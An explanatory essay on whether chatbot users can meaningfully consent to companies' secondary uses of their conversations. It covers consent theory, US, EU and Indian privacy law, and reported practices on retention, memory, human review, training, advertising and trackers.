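# Can users meaningfully consent to how conversational AI uses what they tell it?

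## What meaningful consent requires

Many people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a close friend. The companies that run these systems often keep the conversations and may put them to secondary uses, meaning any use beyond answering the user. Staff or contractors may read a conversation to check its quality or safety, engineers may train a model on it (use it as data for adjusting the model's parameters), and an advertising business may use it to choose which advertisements the user sees. Companies usually defend these uses by pointing out that they told users about them and that users agreed. Under this arrangement, called notice and consent, a company may use personal data if it has described the use and the person has agreed or not objected.

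Whether the defence works depends on what counts as agreeing. Tapping "Accept" is agreement of a sort, and continuing to type after a company changes its terms may be too. Judging whether either is meaningful consent requires a standard based on why consent matters.

### What consent does

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon's cut would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. She has a right not to be cut, and by agreeing she waives that right only for this surgeon and this operation.

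Only the person who holds a claim, or someone she has authorised, can waive it. A user who tells a chatbot about her sister's miscarriage can waive her own claims over the conversation but not her sister's. A waiver also does not make the act a good idea, since a patient can consent to an operation she does not need. Some acts are permissible without consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the operation will save a life. This is not a special kind of consent, since the victim has not agreed to anything.

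People's claim against having their personal data used is less obvious than their claim against being cut with a knife. Using a fact about someone causes no physical injury, and people disagree about how much control anyone should have over such facts. Still, most people would accept that a friend who repeats a confidence, or a doctor who sells case notes, wrongs the person who confided in them, even if no harm follows. Telling a chatbot about a diagnosis or a failing marriage is closer to those cases than to making a remark that a passer-by overhears in the street.

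### The five conditions

Agreement counts as meaningful consent only if it is informed, voluntary, specific to a use, actively given and possible to withdraw. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) take the first four conditions from European law, and add from a World Economic Forum report that a real choice is one people can later revoke or adjust. To see what each condition is for, suppose a patient signs a form agreeing to her surgeon's proposal to remove her gallbladder.

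A patient's consent to surgery is informed if she understands the facts that bear on her decision, such as what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what happens if she refuses. Her consent is not informed if the surgeon doesn't mention the risk of injury to the bile duct, or if the hospital discloses it only on page nine of a form in a language she reads badly, because consent depends on what she understands. She does not need to know surgery, but how much she does need to know is disputed. The same dispute arises over data, where few users could follow a full account of how training works.

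Patients often consent to unpleasant operations because the alternative is worse, and having poor options does not by itself make their choice involuntary. Consent becomes doubtful when someone exploits a patient's need to get her to agree to something else, as when a hospital refuses to operate unless she also joins an unrelated drug trial. A company that makes training on chats a condition of service might be setting ordinary commercial terms, or it might be exploiting people who have come to depend on the product. Which description fits is one of the main disagreements about chatbots.

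If a surgeon removes a patient's gallbladder as agreed and the hospital then sells the tissue to a laboratory, the sale needs separate permission because the patient consented only to the operation. Secondary uses of conversations raise the same problem. A user who describes her symptoms to get an answer has not thereby agreed to the company's other uses of what she wrote.

Meaningful consent must be actively given. If a hospital writes to a patient, "We will operate on Tuesday unless you object," it cannot treat her silence as a yes, because she may never have opened the letter. Silence can sometimes express agreement, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and everyone present has heard the question and could easily speak up. But a company looking at an untouched setting cannot tell a contented user from one who never knew the setting existed. This is the moral difference between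 opt-in, where a use is off until the user turns it on, and opt-out, where it is on until the user turns it off. An opt-out gives people a way to refuse, which is worth something, but a user who has done nothing has not actively agreed.

Finally, the patient can change her mind on the morning of the operation, because signing the form doesn't oblige her to go ahead. Once the surgeon has removed her gallbladder, though, withdrawing consent can't undo the operation. Training on chats has a similar limit. A company can easily leave a conversation out of the next training run, but removing its influence from a model already trained is much harder.

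### How notice became the rule for personal data

Notice and consent began as part of a larger set of rules for people who keep records about others. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published a report on privacy and data collection, and over the next 25 years government agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe published further reports, guidelines and model codes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed these documents in *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998), a chapter of a report to Congress, and found five principles common to all of them: notice, choice or consent, access to one's own data, integrity and security, and enforcement with some means of redress. Several of the principles besides consent, especially security, protect people who have never read a notice.

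On the early commercial web, notice spread much faster than choice, access and security. In July 1999 the FTC told Congress about a study commissioned by the Online Privacy Alliance, an industry group. About 93% of the websites in the study posted at least one statement about their information practices, but only 22% implemented all four principles. In a second sample of sites, 10% did. The gap is unsurprising, since a site can satisfy the notice principle by posting a page of text, while access and security take engineering and money. A year later the FTC concluded that self-regulation would not be enough and recommended legislation.

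Congress has not passed a general privacy statute. Without one, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the FTC has relied on Section Five of the FTC Act and the fair information principles to require businesses to disclose their data practices and abide by what they disclose. Online, businesses give this notice in a privacy policy, a public legal document that describes what a company collects and why. This leaves users to find the policy, understand it and decide whether to go elsewhere.

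### Three legal versions

Governments have since built quite different laws on this foundation. The laws differ mainly in what a company needs before it may use personal data at all. European lawyers call this a legal basis, meaning a reason the law accepts for using the data. The differences show in a case where a user tells a chatbot that she is three months behind on her rent and a company wants to train on the conversation.

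In the United States, a user's legal protection depends mostly on which state she lives in. A privacy expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the prospects of a federal law that year "vanishingly small". Proposals in 2022, 2024 and 2026 all ran into disputes over how far a national standard should override state law. Nearly half the states have broad privacy statutes, according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026), and Quinlan lists new laws that take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Solove writes that nearly all the state laws follow the notice-and-choice model, in which the company decides what to collect and describes it. Residents of most of these states can opt out of targeted advertising, profiling and the sale of their data. Most of the laws require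 opt-in for sensitive data, though they disagree about which data are sensitive. Maryland goes further than most by strictly limiting how much data companies may collect.

California's law is the broadest of these, but it does not prohibit a company from collecting personal data, as King and colleagues point out. It gives residents rights they can use after collection, including the rights to know what a company holds, to delete it and to limit the use of sensitive information. The opt-out right in the California Civil Code's *Consumers’ Right to Opt Out of Sale or Sharing of Personal Information* (2022) applies to businesses that sell personal information to third parties or share it with them. That right does not seem to cover a company that trains its own model on the message about the rent without passing it to anyone. If the company's privacy policy describes the training, the company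 may not need the user's agreement in any form.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, by contrast, prohibits anyone from processing personal data without a legal basis. When that basis is consent, the regulation requires something close to the five conditions. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Under this rule, the website Deceptive Patterns lists the case of Planet49, which ran an online lottery. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box for tracking cookies, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a player who left the box ticked had not consented.

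Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must make the request stand out and put it in plain language. It must let people withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Anyone assessing whether consent was free must give great weight to whether the company made a service conditional on data the service does not need. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that asks customers for their sexual orientation or political beliefs. A customer who thinks she has to answer to get her films has given "tied consent", which is not free. The regulation sets a lower bar for what people must be told. Its preamble requires that they know at least who the company is and what it intends to use their data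 for, and someone could know both and still have little idea what will happen to her words.

A company can often avoid having to meet this strict definition because consent is only one of six legal bases in Article 6. Processing is also lawful if the company needs it to perform a contract with the person, to comply with a legal obligation, to protect someone's life, or to carry out a public task. The sixth basis, legitimate interests, covers processing that serves the interests of the company or a third party unless the person's own interests or rights override them. The company in the rent example could therefore ask for the user's consent, or it could argue that the user's interests and rights don't override its interest in a better model. Kyi and colleagues report from earlier research that people in industry often turned to the other bases where consent was unworkable, for instance for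 data they had already collected. The company would have fewer options if the user had mentioned depression instead of rent, because Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. The Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them up against the existing text.

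India's legislature gave consent a larger role. Under *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), a company may use personal data only with the person's consent or for one of a closed list of "legitimate uses", most of which concern state functions, court orders, emergencies and employment. Despite the similar name, the list contains no equivalent of legitimate interests, and Bird & Bird's *Decrypting India's New Data Protection Law* notes that it has no contract basis either. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action.

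The Indian act also limits what people can consent to. In one of its illustrations, a user agrees to let a telemedicine app process her data for medical services and read her phone's contact list. Her consent covers only the medical services, because the app does not need her contacts to provide them. In another, a customer buying insurance also agrees to give up her right to complain to the regulator, and the act makes that part of her consent invalid.

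This constraint limits which data a company can use more than what it can use them for. The act requires the data to be necessary for the purpose stated in the company's notice, but it allows any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid. If a chatbot company lists "improving our models" as a separate purpose and asks for consent to it, users' conversations will probably count as necessary.

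Section 7(a) provides a second opening by letting a company use data for the specified purpose for which a person volunteered them, until she indicates that she does not consent. The act's example is someone who messages an estate agent for help finding a flat. The agent may use her details to search for one and must stop when she no longer wants help. A message to a chatbot is similar, so the company could answer the question about rent without requesting consent. On a natural reading, section 7(a) does not cover training, because the user did not send the message to improve a model. A company might reply that the act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose mentioned in the notice, and that its notice mentioned training. If regulators accepted that argument, companies could train on much of what people type until they objected, even though the law appears to require opt-in consent.

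Indian users cannot yet rely on most of this because the substantive provisions apply from 13 May 2027 (Singh, Inuganti and Sahay, *The practicalities of implementing India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, 2026). The act also creates consent managers, registered intermediaries through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported in November that companies could already begin applying for registration.

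### Valid, meaningful and protective

Arguments about consent to data use often confuse three questions. Whether consent is legally valid depends on a statute and on what the company can prove. Whether it is morally meaningful depends on the five conditions, and therefore on what the user understood and how free she was to refuse. Whether it protects people depends on what happens to them afterwards.

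A European user who doesn't read the sentence beside a consent box has probably still given legally valid consent by ticking it, provided the box was clear, separate and not pre-ticked, because the company did everything the regulation requires. But she has not given informed consent in the moral sense. Informed agreement can also be legally invalid. The law would disregard the agreement of the telemedicine patient in the Indian illustration even if she knew exactly what the app would do with her contacts and was happy to share them. A thoughtful seventeen-year-old in India is in a similar position, because the act treats everyone under eighteen as a child.

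Even consent that meets all five conditions may not protect a person from harm. A user can understand that contractors may read her conversations, agree to it freely, and then find that one of them has leaked what she wrote about her divorce. Her consent was sound, but it did nothing to prevent the leak. A limit on how long the company kept the conversation, or on who could open it, would have helped her. The European Union's regulation already includes similar protections. It requires companies to keep data secure, collect no more than they need for their purpose, and delete what they no longer need. These duties apply whichever legal basis a company relies on and whether or not the user has read the privacy policy.

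## What companies do with what users tell a chatbot

Suppose a woman named Ruth, using a free chatbot account, types: "I've had a headache almost every day for six weeks, worst in the mornings. My brother had a brain tumour at about my age. I haven't told Martin because he'd panic and we're halfway through buying a house. Is it worth bothering the doctor?"

In four sentences, Ruth has disclosed her symptoms, her brother's illness, a worry she is keeping from her husband and a large purchase. She wants only an answer, but the company may do other things with her message, depending on which company it is, where she lives, whether she pays for the service and which settings she has changed. Outsiders know about most of this only from the companies' own policies and help pages, though reporters and researchers have checked parts of it.

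### The answer and the stored copy

To answer Ruth, the service combines her message with the company's standing instructions, the earlier part of the chat and anything it has saved about her, then sends it all to a model on the company's servers (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, *Tracking Conversations*, 2026). If she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI also logs her IP address, the time, her type of device and her rough location. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026, last updated on 24 August) gives the company's contract with the user as the legal basis for answering her prompts. This use is hard to object to because she asked for it.

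The service also writes a short title for the conversation, perhaps "Persistent morning headaches", and lists it in a sidebar so she can find it again. Outside companies can sometimes read that title.

OpenAI keeps the conversation until Ruth deletes it, and then removes it within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal duties, security and abuse, and for text that it had already separated from her account while she had training switched on. King and colleagues found that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, although deleting a conversation shortens the five-year period. Meta gave no figure and wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it". King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as retaining chats indefinitely, and they suspect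 that all six developers in their study keep at least some chats indefinitely for safety investigations or quality checks.

A thief can also steal a stored chat, or a litigant can demand it, as OpenAI complained when The New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations for its lawsuit.

### Memory

Memory is a feature that stores facts from past chats and uses them in later ones. Some chatbots save only what a user asks them to remember. Others, including ChatGPT, also select details to save automatically. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that from 10 April 2025 the feature could draw on all of a user's past chats. Paying customers got this first. King and colleagues found that personalisation was on by default in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

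Ruth might be glad of this, because if she asks for a running plan three weeks from now, the reply could take her headaches into account without her explaining them again. She might be less glad if the headaches came up while Martin was looking over her shoulder. In the June version of its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI gave the example of suggesting conversation topics based on what a user had discussed before.

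Ruth has to take more than one step to remove the headaches from ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI explains on its help page that the option "Don't mention this again" makes the subject less likely to come up but leaves the original source in place. Another option deletes the remembered summary and turns memory off, but past chats remain, so she also has to delete the conversation. ChatGPT can show her which past chats or files contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

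In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compares the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He treats memory as a separate privacy problem because the other uses of user data draw on it. A remembered fact can shape an advertisement, be read by a human reviewer or be exposed in a data breach long after the user has forgotten the chat it came from.

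### Automated checks and human readers

Companies run conversations through classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of fraud, abuse or danger. OpenAI states in its European policy that it monitors content on its platforms for these purposes, and it relies on legal obligations and legitimate interests, rather than consent, to do so. Ruth's question about headaches probably wouldn't have triggered a classifier, but it might have if she had added that she couldn't see the point of carrying on.

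Christakis reports that one of the five providers may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Those scores would be information about Ruth that she never typed and would not find in her chats. OpenAI also estimates whether a user is under 18, using signals such as when she uses ChatGPT and the general topics she discusses.

Christakis found that every provider he compared reserved the right to let staff or contractors read consumer conversations for quality, safety, enforcement or support. Only Google put a prominent warning in the product, telling Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy, though it disconnects the reviewed copy from their account.

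*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site, into OpenAI's Project Lily. Contractors read real conversations and rated the replies. They did not see usernames, but above each prompt they could see a summary of ChatGPT's saved memories about the user, which sometimes showed what the user had previously used ChatGPT for and where they might live. OpenAI said that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information, but it acknowledges on its page about the model that the filter makes mistakes and can miss uncommon identifiers.

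A filter that worked perfectly on Ruth's message would remove Martin's name. The reviewer would still read about a woman with six weeks of headaches, a brother who had a brain tumour, a house purchase and a husband who doesn't know. The story would be anonymous to a stranger in another country, but a reviewer who lived in the same town might be able to identify her from the memory summary.

Contract workers who reviewed chat transcripts for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details, according to Business Insider interviews cited by King and colleagues. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the workers shared with them. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that they may see some on personalisation projects, in line with its published policies and AI terms.

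It is less clear whether OpenAI had told its users that humans may read their chats. When 404 Media asked where it does so, OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had found references to human review in OpenAI's documents in 2025, along with advice not to type in anything one would not want others to view. However, the main European policy lists outside vendors that may receive data, such as hosting firms, customer service companies and "support and safety services", and no item on the list plainly describes people who read and rate conversations.

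Constantin argues that in Europe, removing usernames doesn't free a company from telling users who will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. On that reading, OpenAI owed Ruth this information when she pressed "send". Anthropic also confirmed to reporters that it uses human reviewers for users whose settings allow it, and said that it removes account identifiers first.

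### Training

King and colleagues studied what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell users about training models on their chats. They collected 28 documents by following the links from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and by opening an account with each chatbot to find documents that appear only inside the product. They tagged the contents by hand, using categories from California's privacy law, some from the GDPR and some new ones for training, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

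The method shows what companies tell people, which may differ from what they do. When a company wrote that it "may" train on some kind of data, King and colleagues generally assumed that it does unless it explicitly ruled this out. This is a reasonable assumption, since a company that reserves a right probably expects to use it, but the wording of a policy isn't direct evidence of what the company does.

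On this reading, all six developers train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot about using interactions to improve services, "including AI models". Anthropic was the exception in May 2025, when it trained only on chats from users who had opted in. It announced a switch to opt-out that August, and King and colleagues updated their findings to include it. In 2026, Christakis still found default training at all five providers he compared, including Grok and DeepSeek, which King and colleagues did not examine.

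Users of most of these services can opt out, but King and colleagues found no clear way to do so at Meta or Amazon. An opt-out also doesn't always apply once the user gives feedback. OpenAI states that it trains on content if the user has training enabled "or if you provide feedback". Christakis found at least two providers where a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation, without warning. If Ruth had opted out months ago and then clicked the thumbs-up because the reply calmed her, what she wrote about her brother's tumour could still go into the training data.

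Companies differ in what user data they train on and what they remove from it first. Of the six, only Microsoft stated that it removes names, contact details and sensitive personal data before training. OpenAI and Anthropic said less specifically that they may use data in de-identified form, and the other three made no such commitment in the documents. Amazon, Google and OpenAI reserved the right to train on uploaded files, which would include a letter from Ruth's optician if she had uploaded one, while Microsoft excluded the contents of such files. Meta said that it also uses posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages.

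Companies also differ in how they treat teenagers' chats. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, and Microsoft accepts them but does not train on their data. Google said it trains on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. King and colleagues concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably treat older children's chats like anyone else's, because those companies' documents set out no separate rules for them.

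The risk to Ruth from training is hard to estimate. A model can reproduce passages of its training data, and Christakis cites research in which leading commercial models produced thousands of words of it when prompted strategically. One message among billions is much less likely to resurface than a famous text that appears in the data many times, but nobody can rule it out.

In Europe, OpenAI cites "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training on what users type, but that basis alone is not enough for health data such as Ruth's. The company would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to cover her message, or a reliable way to keep such messages out of its training data.

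A user would have had to read a lot to learn all this in advance. In nearly every case, King and colleagues found practices in secondary documents that the main privacy policy left out. Google put Gemini's details in a separate notice, Anthropic put its own in a Model Training Notice, and OpenAI spread the relevant facts over six documents, four of them FAQ pages. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, so a user who read every email could still miss a change that mattered to her.

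### Advertising

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. None of the 2025 documents had prepared users for this. The ads appear below replies, and only for adults on the Free plan or Go, a cheap subscription. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads.

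Some later reports seem to contradict this because they describe different places. In *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) wrote on 31 August that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". That matches the terms of the European launch. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes OpenAI's email to users about that launch: "To begin, ads will not be personalised." In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that covers all regions, OpenAI confirms that past chats and memories can inform ads where personalisation is on, and that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Digiday reported that OpenAI would rely on consent before personalising ads in the United Kingdom. Ruth's position therefore depends on where she lives.

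| Where Ruth lives | When ads arrived | Whether her past chats and memories influence them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 February 2026 | Yes, if memory is on, unless she turns personalisation off |
| United Kingdom | August 2026 | Only if she consents |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Late August 2026 | Not at first, and later only if she consents |

The company, the product and the message are the same in all three rows. Christakis confirms that OpenAI enabled personalisation by default for American users, whereas its European policy allows past chats to be used for advertising only with the user's consent. OpenAI can evidently ask users first, and it does so where it is under legal pressure.

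Users who decline personalised ads can still see ads based on their current conversation. OpenAI selects these "generic" ads using the context of the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device, and its European policy gives legitimate interests as the legal basis. Users who want no ads can pay for a Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the free plan with fewer messages and features.

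Ruth shouldn't see an ad under this answer, because OpenAI states that ads may not appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. To apply this rule, OpenAI's software first has to recognise that she is talking about her health. The rule covers where ads appear, but OpenAI does not state on its help page whether a conversation about health can count among the "past chats" used to choose an ad that Ruth sees the following week, when she asks about holidays. Her message also mentioned a house purchase, which would interest mortgage brokers and removal firms, and the stated rule does not clearly stop OpenAI from using that detail to choose ads.

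OpenAI promises that advertisers get only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks, and never see chats, memories, names or email addresses. If Ruth messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only what she sends it.

OpenAI does receive data from advertisers. In the spring of 2026, it changed its American policy to let advertisers send it information about users' purchases, PPC Land reported. By August, advertisers could also target custom audiences and use tools such as the OpenAI Pixel to measure what people did after seeing an ad, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI also advertises its own products. According to a separate help page, it gives social networks and large advertising platforms cookie identifiers, IP addresses and scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers so that they can show its users these ads. It shares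 no conversations for this purpose, and users can opt out in their settings. Some American state laws class the practice as sharing for targeted advertising.

OpenAI reported on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. The company describes advertising as a way to pay for free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription. But advertising also gives the company a reason to want conversations that reveal what people are about to buy.

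Other companies differ on using chatbots for advertising. Jazlan and colleagues cite an October 2025 TechCrunch report that Meta planned to sell targeted ads based on what people tell its AI, and note that Microsoft shows ads in Copilot. According to Christakis, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said at Davos that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign about keeping Claude free of ads. Google and Anthropic could still change their plans, and Christakis asks how long such positions will last as the incentive to earn money from free users grows.

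### Outside companies and trackers

All five providers in Christakis's study promise in some form not to sell users' data. He takes these promises seriously because they mean a company doesn't hand conversations to other businesses to exploit as they like. But a provider can keep its promise and still pass chats to cloud hosts, analytics firms, companies that supply human reviewers, makers of safety tools and customer support contractors. European law generally requires such processors to follow the provider's instructions, and some of them exist to protect users. Christakis objects that users usually can't find out who these firms are, what they can see or how long they keep the data. Gemini and Grok also exchange data with their owners' other services. Christakis proposes a separate "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with strict limits on access and reuse.

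What users tell a chatbot can also reach other companies through trackers. A tracker is code from an analytics or advertising company that a website's owner adds to its pages, usually to see how people use the site or whether an advertisement worked. A tracker on a chatbot's website can send that company what a user asked, just as one on an ordinary website might send a record that someone read an article about headaches.

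*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen to Ruth. When she signs up, a tracker on the page copies her email address from the registration form. After she sends her message, the service titles the conversation "Persistent morning headaches" and puts that title in the page's title field. The next time she clicks, the tracker reads the field and sends the title to the tracking company, just as it would send a headline from a news site. The tracking company can then connect her email address with her headaches, even if nobody at the chatbot company intended that.

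In May 2026, connecting from the eastern United States, Bekos and colleagues tested 25 general-purpose chatbot websites and 17 for health, legal or educational questions. On each site they typed a harmless prompt and a more sensitive one, and recorded everything the browser sent to outside companies. On the health services, the sensitive prompt described symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication. Of the 42 sites, 21 passed conversation titles to trackers, and nine passed on the prompts word for word. Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked some form of conversation content, and 11 of those also leaked the user's email address.

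Jazlan and colleagues ran a smaller test on 20 popular chatbots, using the single prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen of the sites shared some information with at least one outside company. The worst three, ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt, sent the readable text of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can replay a visit. Their privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity, so even a user who read them closely would have been misled about who received the conversation.

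The best-known services did better in that test. ChatGPT passed on an identifier for the chat but none of its text. Intercom, which runs Claude's customer support window, received the user's name and email address, along with a keyword from the prompt that appeared in the page title. Anthropic tells users about many of the outside companies that receive their data, and a support contractor is very different from an advertising network. But few people would guess that opening a chat sends anything to a support company when they haven't asked for support.

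Refusing non-essential cookies gives users some protection from tracking. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their figures describe a user who clicks "Accept" to dismiss the banner. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, compared different consent choices on nine services and found that some trackers load only after the user accepts non-essential cookies. Refusing blocks those trackers but not the others. Oliveira and colleagues found at least one advertising or tracking service in every product they examined. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material such as chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies.

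A private or temporary chat seems to protect users better from trackers. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in this mode on the seven chatbots that offered one, and saw no content or identifying information reach any outside company. Providers hardly advertise this. The notices that appear when a user opens a private chat are mostly about storage, training and personalisation, so Ruth would have no particular reason to choose one to avoid trackers.

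### Business accounts

If Ruth had typed the same message into a chatbot that her employer pays for, much of this would have been different. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in, and it shows no ads on Business or Enterprise plans. Developers can evidently run a chatbot without training on everyone's conversations by default. They protect business customers, who have lawyers and purchasing departments, automatically, but consumers have to find an opt-out setting, which may not exist.

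Better terms for the employer are not always better for Ruth. A separate agreement, rather than OpenAI's European privacy policy, governs content that OpenAI processes for business customers. The policy warns that administrators of a business account may be able to access what its members type. If Ruth mentions her headaches on her work account, someone in her own office could read about them, whereas on her personal account the reader might be a contractor who doesn't know her name.

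## The case for leaving the choice with users

Defenders of notice and consent hold that a user should decide what happens to her own conversations, and that a legislator who wants to decide for her needs a better reason than her failure to read a privacy policy. They can hold this view without defending the notices that companies write now.

### Whose decision it is

Ruth might be glad for her message about headaches to train a model. Her brother had a brain tumour, and if the message could help the next version tell worrying headaches from ordinary ones, she may think that worth a small risk of exposure. Her neighbour, who has the same symptoms and a prying ex-husband, may not want anyone to keep what she writes. Any single rule would conflict with what one of them wants. Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, gives this as one reason regulators like notice,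 since any minimum level of privacy that an official sets in advance may be arbitrary when people's preferences vary so much.

One can also object to making people's choices for them even when those choices would usually be good. If a legislature banned training on health conversations even with the user's consent, it would be overruling Ruth for her own protection. Adults are allowed to take much bigger risks, including joining drug trials and publishing memoirs about their illnesses. Anyone who thinks Ruth should be free to describe her headaches on a public blog has to explain why she should not be free to give OpenAI the same description.

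The charge of paternalism doesn't apply to every restriction, since a rule might protect Ruth's brother, whose tumour she also mentioned in the message. The charge also assumes that Ruth made a choice. If she never saw the training setting, a ban doesn't override any decision of hers. Someone who wants to leave the choice with users can accept both points and conclude that the company should ask Ruth properly.

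### What users gain from sharing

*The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, a policy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), makes the economic version of the argument. It tends to favour markets over detailed regulation. ICLE describes its mission on its *About Us* page as promoting the methods of law and economics in policy debates. It lists "industry partners" among its supporters, but takes no government grants and does no contract research.

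ICLE argues that a model is of limited use without information about its user. A law firm's assistant needs the firm's format for briefs, and a programmer's needs the existing code. Context can also make a system safer, because a model with more information about the person asking is less likely to refuse a harmless question or miss a dangerous one. If Ruth mentioned blurred vision a month later, she would benefit if the chatbot could still use what she had told it about her headaches.

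This is a good argument for memory but a much weaker one for training, and it hardly bears on advertising. Ruth's chatbot can use her history to answer her without anyone adding that history to a training set. ICLE cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI, but that figure covers all use of generative AI, personalised or not. The brief's main examples also come from workplaces, and chatbot companies typically already leave business customers' conversations out of training.

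If training on conversations makes the next model better, everyone who uses it gains, including people who shared nothing. Each user therefore has some reason to leave the sharing to others. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would leave a company with a skewed sample. Kyi and colleagues raise this problem about browser extensions that reject all tracking. Leaving the choice with users means accepting that respecting refusals will sometimes produce worse data.

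ICLE doesn't claim that the market for privacy works well now, and it compares chatbots to used cars, following a well-known argument in economics. Sellers know whether a car is sound but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that allows for the chance of a bad one. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which leaves a larger share of bad cars on the market. Chatbot companies likewise know how long they keep conversations and what they do with them, and ICLE concedes that users have no practical way to check. Users who fear misuse may hold back the details that would make the product useful, and a company then gains little from being careful.

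Most of the brief's remedies aim to make companies' promises believable. Companies would publish standard descriptions of what they collect and why, and offer clear opt-outs. They could also volunteer to have independent auditors certify that they did what they said. Consumer protection law would punish broken promises and stop companies from rewriting their terms after they had collected the data.

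ICLE also proposes, as a guiding principle, that companies use data only for the purposes for which users shared it, which is stricter than its general outlook would suggest. Taken literally, the principle would forbid training on Ruth's message unless she agreed separately. That is close to opt-in, though the brief mostly recommends opt-outs.

### Replacing bad notices with better ones

Critics of notice point out that few people read privacy policies and fewer understand them. Calo accepts this, and also that tables, icons and labels have improved understanding only marginally. But Calo argues that critics have given up on notice before testing forms of it other than writing and symbols.

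Calo's main alternative is "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product. Digital cameras are silent, so lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that camera phones make a shutter sound. Anyone nearby would know when someone took a picture, without reading anything. The look of a website can have a similar effect. Calo describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which people answered personal questions more honestly on a brightly coloured page headed "How BAD R U???" than on one with sober colours and an official-looking seal. A regulator could require the sober design wherever a site collects sensitive information, to put people on their guard.

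A company can also show people what it has done with their own data instead of describing its practices in general. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a testing programme that showed users the data it had collected from their computers and asked for approval before sending it. A chatbot company could do the same for human review by showing Ruth her message as a contractor would see it after filtering, before asking her to agree. She would learn more from this than from a statement that a filter removes personal information.

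Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that it would be imprudent to give up existing tools "for better tools we may never get." Critics of notice usually want laws that restrict what companies do, and Susser thought such laws unlikely in the United States. This argument supports keeping notices more than it supports relying on consent, because the FTC can enforce a company's published promises even if no user has read them.

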